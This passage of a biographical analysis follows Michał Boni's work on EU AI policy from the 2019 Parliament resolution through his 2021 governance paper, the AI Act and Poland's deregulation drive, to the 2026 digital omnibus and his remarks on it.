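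The resolution was weaker on two points. LIBE wanted the Commission to oppose the development and use of autonomous weapons powered by AI. The resolution asked the Commission to deny EU funding to "weaponised AI" and said that humans should remain in command of automated weapons, although the Parliament had called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons in a separate text five months earlier. The resolution also warned that publishing a system's code would not reveal its biases, could help people manipulate the system and might discourage companies from research.

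Members disagreed most about whether the EU needed a general law on AI. Agence Europe's *MEPs want artificial intelligence to be 'made in Europe', 'ethical' and 'human-centred'* quotes the rapporteur, the British Conservative Ashley Fox, as wanting "a positive report" that would help the technology to thrive. Petitjean's *Artificial intelligence European Parliament calls for a strategy on data* reports that groups on the left were keener on legislation. The resolution was closer to Fox's position, advising caution about any comprehensive law and suggesting rules for particular sectors instead. LIBE had asked for a regulatory framework to control algorithms, without saying whether this should be a single law.

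The Parliament adopted the resolution on 12 February 2019 by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*. The resolution was not binding, and its advice on legislation did not last. In 2020 the Parliament asked for a regulation on the ethics of AI, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which covers all sectors. The Act includes duties similar to some of LIBE's demands, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine and using representative data. Many expert groups and institutions were making the same recommendations by then, so the similarity is not evidence of Boni's influence on the law.

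### "Youth 2018" and the 2019 election

Boni received an award for his work on research and innovation as a Member of the European Parliament in 2016, according to Aspen Institute CE. Towards the end of his term, he worked on "Youth 2018", the successor to "Youth 2011".

He stood for re-election in May 2019. Civic Platform ran with several other opposition parties as the European Coalition, which took 38.5% of the national vote against 45.4% for Law and Justice. The coalition won seats in Warsaw, but Boni did not win one, and his term ended on 1 July.

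## Research, teaching and public statements on AI, 2019 to 2026

After leaving the European Parliament in July 2019, Boni turned to university teaching, policy research and public speaking. He wrote a paper on AI governance in 2021 and one on deregulation in 2025. Since August 2024 he has chaired the management board of the Digital Poland Foundation, a non-profit funded by companies.

### Posts since 2019

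| Organisation | Boni's role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| SWPS University, Warsaw | Assistant professor | Start date unknown |
| Martens Centre, Brussels | Senior research associate | Contributor since at least April 2020 |
| SME Europe | Senior adviser and "senator" on digital policy | In 2021 or later; exact dates unknown |
| Digital Poland Foundation | Chair of the management board | Since August 2024 |

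According to SWPS University, Boni teaches cultural studies students how new technologies affect the world, and management students how to use digital technology to develop new business models. His classes for psychology and computer science students cover AI in health care and city management. He also holds seminars on subjects such as managing platforms and data.

The Martens Centre, the EPP's think tank, states that it receives financial support from the European Parliament, which accepts no liability for the opinions in the centre's publications. In 2018 the EU raised the limit on the Parliament's funding of party foundations to 95% of their eligible costs. The centre's journal, European View, also published Boni's article "The ethical dimension of human–artificial intelligence collaboration".

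SME Europe, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, is also linked to the EPP. According to the European Economic Congress, Boni has sat on the board of the Digital Enlightenment Forum, where he worked on digital rights, and has cooperated with European University Cyprus on cybersecurity.

### The Digital Poland Foundation

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital Poland* describes the foundation as a privately funded body, founded in 2017, that brings together Polish and international companies. The foundation is separate from the EU-funded Digital Poland programme that Boni helped to shape as a minister. Its council approved Boni's appointment on 5 August 2024 (Digital Poland Foundation, 2024). He succeeded Dominika Bettman, and the council reappointed him in July 2025 and June 2026.

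In July 2025 the Digital Poland Foundation (2025) thanked nine founders for their support:

- Baker McKenzie Polska (law)
- Fujitsu and Motorola (technology)
- Polpharma (medicines)
- Symfonia (business software)
- Ringier Axel Springer Polska and TVN Warner Bros. Discovery (media)
- T-Mobile Polska (telecoms)
- Visa (payments)

The previous year's list of founders and partners included Lenovo and the mobile operator Play. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform also lists Microsoft as a participant.

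Many of these companies handle large amounts of personal data or sell digital services, so they have a direct interest in the rules Boni comments on. Igor Zacharjasz, who chairs the council that appoints Boni, was a Visa executive when he became chair. There is no evidence that the companies dictate what Boni says, and long before he joined the foundation he had argued for rules that small firms could manage. But when he calls for lighter regulation, he also speaks for an organisation whose backers would benefit from it.

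Much of the Digital Poland Foundation's work is education and coordination. It launched AI Poland with the National Chamber of Commerce for Electronics and Telecommunications, and by July 2025 more than 40 organisations supported the initiative. It also runs a digital skills project for older people. For the year starting in June 2026, it planned reports on disinformation and the EU's digital identity wallet, help for small companies, and teaching about protecting children online.

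### The 2021 paper on AI governance

Boni's main work on AI since 2019 is *Artificial Intelligence and Governance: Going Beyond Ethics*, a Martens Centre research paper. He opens the summary by asking whether people can keep control of the technology or whether it will take control of humanity. He then asks which tools would keep AI development under control and, above all, multiply the opportunities it offers.

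The subtitle refers to the debate at the time. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Boni kept the guidelines' vocabulary and still wanted a "human-centric and principled approach", but he considered principles insufficient unless developers applied them when designing a system, someone checked the results, and the law backed both.

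His model combines two checks. The first, which he describes as the existing method, analyses a system's consequences after the fact, including unintended ones. The second is an impact assessment early in development, when designers can still change the system cheaply. He also wanted continuing evaluation of how AI systems work in everyday use.

Boni sets three conditions for this model:

- a clear system for collecting, processing and sharing data that fully respects fundamental rights and cybersecurity
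- transparent rules between the people who use AI, whether as workers, citizens or consumers, and those who design and deploy it
- risk assessments, together with mechanisms to manage the risks they find

The second condition includes what Boni calls "symmetry of information". An employee who gets a bad rating from an algorithm usually knows far less about the rating than the company that built the algorithm. Practical explanations of how the algorithm reached the rating would narrow that gap.

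Boni asks for "democratic oversight" through the open participation of all partners, and for science and society to validate AI systems. The summary does not name a body to do this or explain what would happen if the partners disagreed. This is the weakest part of the model, because companies, workers and regulators often want different things from an AI system and someone has to decide between them. Boni does recognise the political difficulty, and calls for compromises between EU institutions and interested groups, between the institutions and member states, and between political groups that he thought were concentrating on their differences.

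Boni argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had shown how useful AI was and left no time to lose in developing it. That assessment was optimistic, since most of the tools researchers had built to diagnose the disease from chest scans proved unfit for hospital use. His urgency was new. In 2017 he had relayed the industry's warning that it might be too early for liability rules on robots, but by 2021 he urgently wanted an "adequate framework", starting with a revision of existing law and possibly followed by new legislation.

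### The AI Act, proposed and adopted

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Martens Centre's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* (2021) gave 29 April as the launch date of Boni's paper, too late for it to have influenced the proposal. The paper and the proposal nevertheless had much in common. The Commission divided AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and required openness about some others.

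| Boni's demand | Commission's proposal, 2021 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People stay in control | Human oversight of high-risk systems | The same |
| A clear model for data use | Training data for high-risk systems must be representative and free of errors | The same, but free of errors only as far as possible |
| Impact assessment at an early stage | Providers check high-risk systems before putting them on the market | Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain systems |
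| Symmetry of information | Instructions for organisations that use high-risk systems; people must know when they are dealing with AI | People can also demand an explanation of certain decisions |
| Oversight by all partners, science and society | National authorities, with a board to coordinate them | Also an AI Office in the Commission, an advisory forum for interested groups and a panel of independent scientists |

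The final law is closer to Boni's model than the proposal was, especially on explanations and outside participation, though many other people had asked for the same changes. The law is also clearer than his summary about who supervises whom. National authorities enforce most of the rules, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks.

The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Boni wrote his paper before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its summary does not treat such models as a separate problem. General-purpose models are hard to regulate under a scheme based on the risk of each use, because their developers cannot foresee everything customers will do with them.

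The timetable has been slow by the standard Boni set. The Act took just over three years from proposal to publication in July 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bans on unacceptable uses took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions followed on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027. The Act will apply in full from 2 August 2028, when the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, take effect.

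One reason for the delay is that companies lack technical standards for meeting the high-risk requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Boni called practical implementation "essential" in 2021, and it has proved harder than agreeing on the law.

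### Deregulation and the Polish example

By 2025 Boni was more worried about how the EU's many digital laws worked together. In the Martens Centre's *The Polish Case of Deregulation* (30 November 2025), he argued that Europe could not become more competitive unless it simplified its rules considerably and fairly soon.

He complained that national governments add requirements when they put EU law into effect (known as gold-plating), so a company operating in several countries faces different rules in each. He also objected that EU laws on related subjects are inconsistent and that companies have to report similar information more than once. In his view, governments offer too little guidance and make too little use of software that could automate compliance. He said small and medium-sized companies suffer most because they have fewer staff to handle the paperwork.

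As a first step, Boni recommended the "bottom-up" method that Poland had adopted that year, in which businesses and citizens identify the rules that cause trouble. In February 2025 Prime Minister Tusk challenged Rafał Brzoska, head of the parcel company InPost, to collect proposals from business. Volunteers in Brzoska's initiative, SprawdzaMY (roughly "we are checking"), selected and drafted proposals, and a government team under minister Maciej Berek decided with the ministries which to accept.

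XYZ.pl's *Poland's deregulation drive* gives the results after one year, most of them from Berek.

| Stage, February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Ideas submitted to SprawdzaMY | More than 16,000 |
| Proposals from the deregulation team and ministries | 522 |
| Accepted by the government | 354 |
| Carried out | 193 |
| Already in effect | 126 |
| Blocked by the president's veto | 18 |

The government had therefore carried out just over half of what it accepted. It had originally promised to implement 100 changes within 100 days, out of 300 that business was to prepare.

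The government raised the value above which public contracts need a full procurement procedure from 130,000 to 170,000 złoty (about €31,000 to €40,000). Berek estimated that this would make it simpler for public bodies to award contracts worth 1.5 billion złoty. Businesses also wanted to stop having to give employees a tax form on paper, and the finance ministry replied that the law had never required it. This is a good argument for Boni's method, because officials working alone would probably not have discovered the misunderstanding.

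The totals are a weaker measure of the overall burden because they count a minor correction and a major reform equally and leave out new rules that the government introduced in the meantime. Berek acknowledged that ministries kept producing overregulated drafts, including one for a statutory fee of 2.56 złoty, indexed annually. An article on 4liberty.eu accuses the government of adopting other policies that were "inconsistent with the very idea of deregulation". Boni was also recommending a programme of Tusk, the prime minister he had once served, in a publication from the think tank of the EPP, to which Tusk's party belongs.

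The method has another limit for the digital rules covered in Boni's paper, because Poland cannot rewrite the GDPR or the AI Act, and only the EU can remove overlaps between them. A national government can remove gold-plating by itself, and SprawdzaMY lists among its achievements an "EU plus zero" principle, under which Poland adds nothing to EU requirements. Businesses in Poland have shown that they can find unnecessary rules, but the EU would need its own procedure to act on what they find.

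### The digital omnibus

The EU's main attempt to simplify its digital rules is the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws. Boni calls it "upcoming" in his paper, so he evidently wrote before the Commission presented it on 19 November 2025. Its two parts have progressed at different speeds.

The part on AI is now law. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The changes postpone the main high-risk rules by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. Lawmakers also banned "nudifier" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people. The new prohibitions apply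 from 2 December 2026, according to the Parliament's timeline.

The part on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity was still under negotiation in October 2026. A company hit by a cyberattack may have to notify several authorities under different laws. The Commission had proposed a single point for reporting security incidents, which would address one of Boni's complaints. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. The member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI on such data and modernise the rules on third-party cookies, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

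Two weeks earlier, the camps in the Parliament were still far apart, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Campaign groups objected most to the rule on AI training, which they called a blanket permission.

### The talk of April 2026

On 22 April 2026, while the EU was still working on both parts of the package, Boni spoke in a debate on "Technology, People, Balance" at the European Economic Congress in Katowice. The only detailed account is *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by his own organisation, the Digital Poland Foundation, so the wording and emphasis may not be his.

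Boni warned that badly trained and unchecked AI can reinforce prejudice and lead to wrong decisions and discrimination. He wanted the law to ensure that companies reduce these risks, but without excessive regulation, and he wanted developers to consider ethics from the design stage. He also called for programmes to help people of all ages adapt to working with AI. The summary describes AI as "only a tool" but also mentions the threat of its autonomy. Boni hoped to avoid this threat through global standards, well-informed politicians and business leaders, and wide cooperation.

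He was most critical of technology companies that seek profit at any cost, and said that breaches of privacy and opaque algorithms can cause addiction and harm the youngest people. Most of the foundation's backers are not social media companies, so this criticism was unlikely to offend many of them. But it shows that Boni wants platforms regulated even though he supports simpler rules. The EU regulates these harms mainly through the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to children.

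In principle, the talk is compatible with the 2025 paper. People are no less protected when a company reports an incident once instead of three times, and removing national additions can leave a common level of protection in place. Boni's position is harder to maintain when a rule is expensive for companies but useful to the people it protects. He asks for rules that are not "excessive" but offers no test for which ones are.

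The AI part of the omnibus is such a case, and critics object to it for opposite reasons. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, argues in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* that the package reduces the liability of AI providers and that the EU gave in to pressure from the United States and American companies. PISM expects the EU to lose the influence over global standards that Boni wants it to have, and thinks European companies may suffer too. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes that gave Brussels more time.

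Both criticisms have merit. Until December 2027, job applicants rejected by a biased system will have to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and the GDPR, without the AI Act's requirements for recruitment software. Those requirements will then take effect largely unchanged, so companies have gained time but little simplification. The delay is easier to defend, because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were ready. The delay fits Boni's request for "thoughtfully implemented" rules, but it also postpones the legal guarantees he asked for in the same talk.

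The dispute over training data would be a harder test of his views. In 2018 he wrote that AI improves when companies can use more data, and in 2021 that data use must fully respect fundamental rights. To judge the Council's position, he would have to decide how much protection he would give up for better AI. No statement by Boni on AI from the second half of 2026 has been found, so it is not known whether he supports the Council's position.
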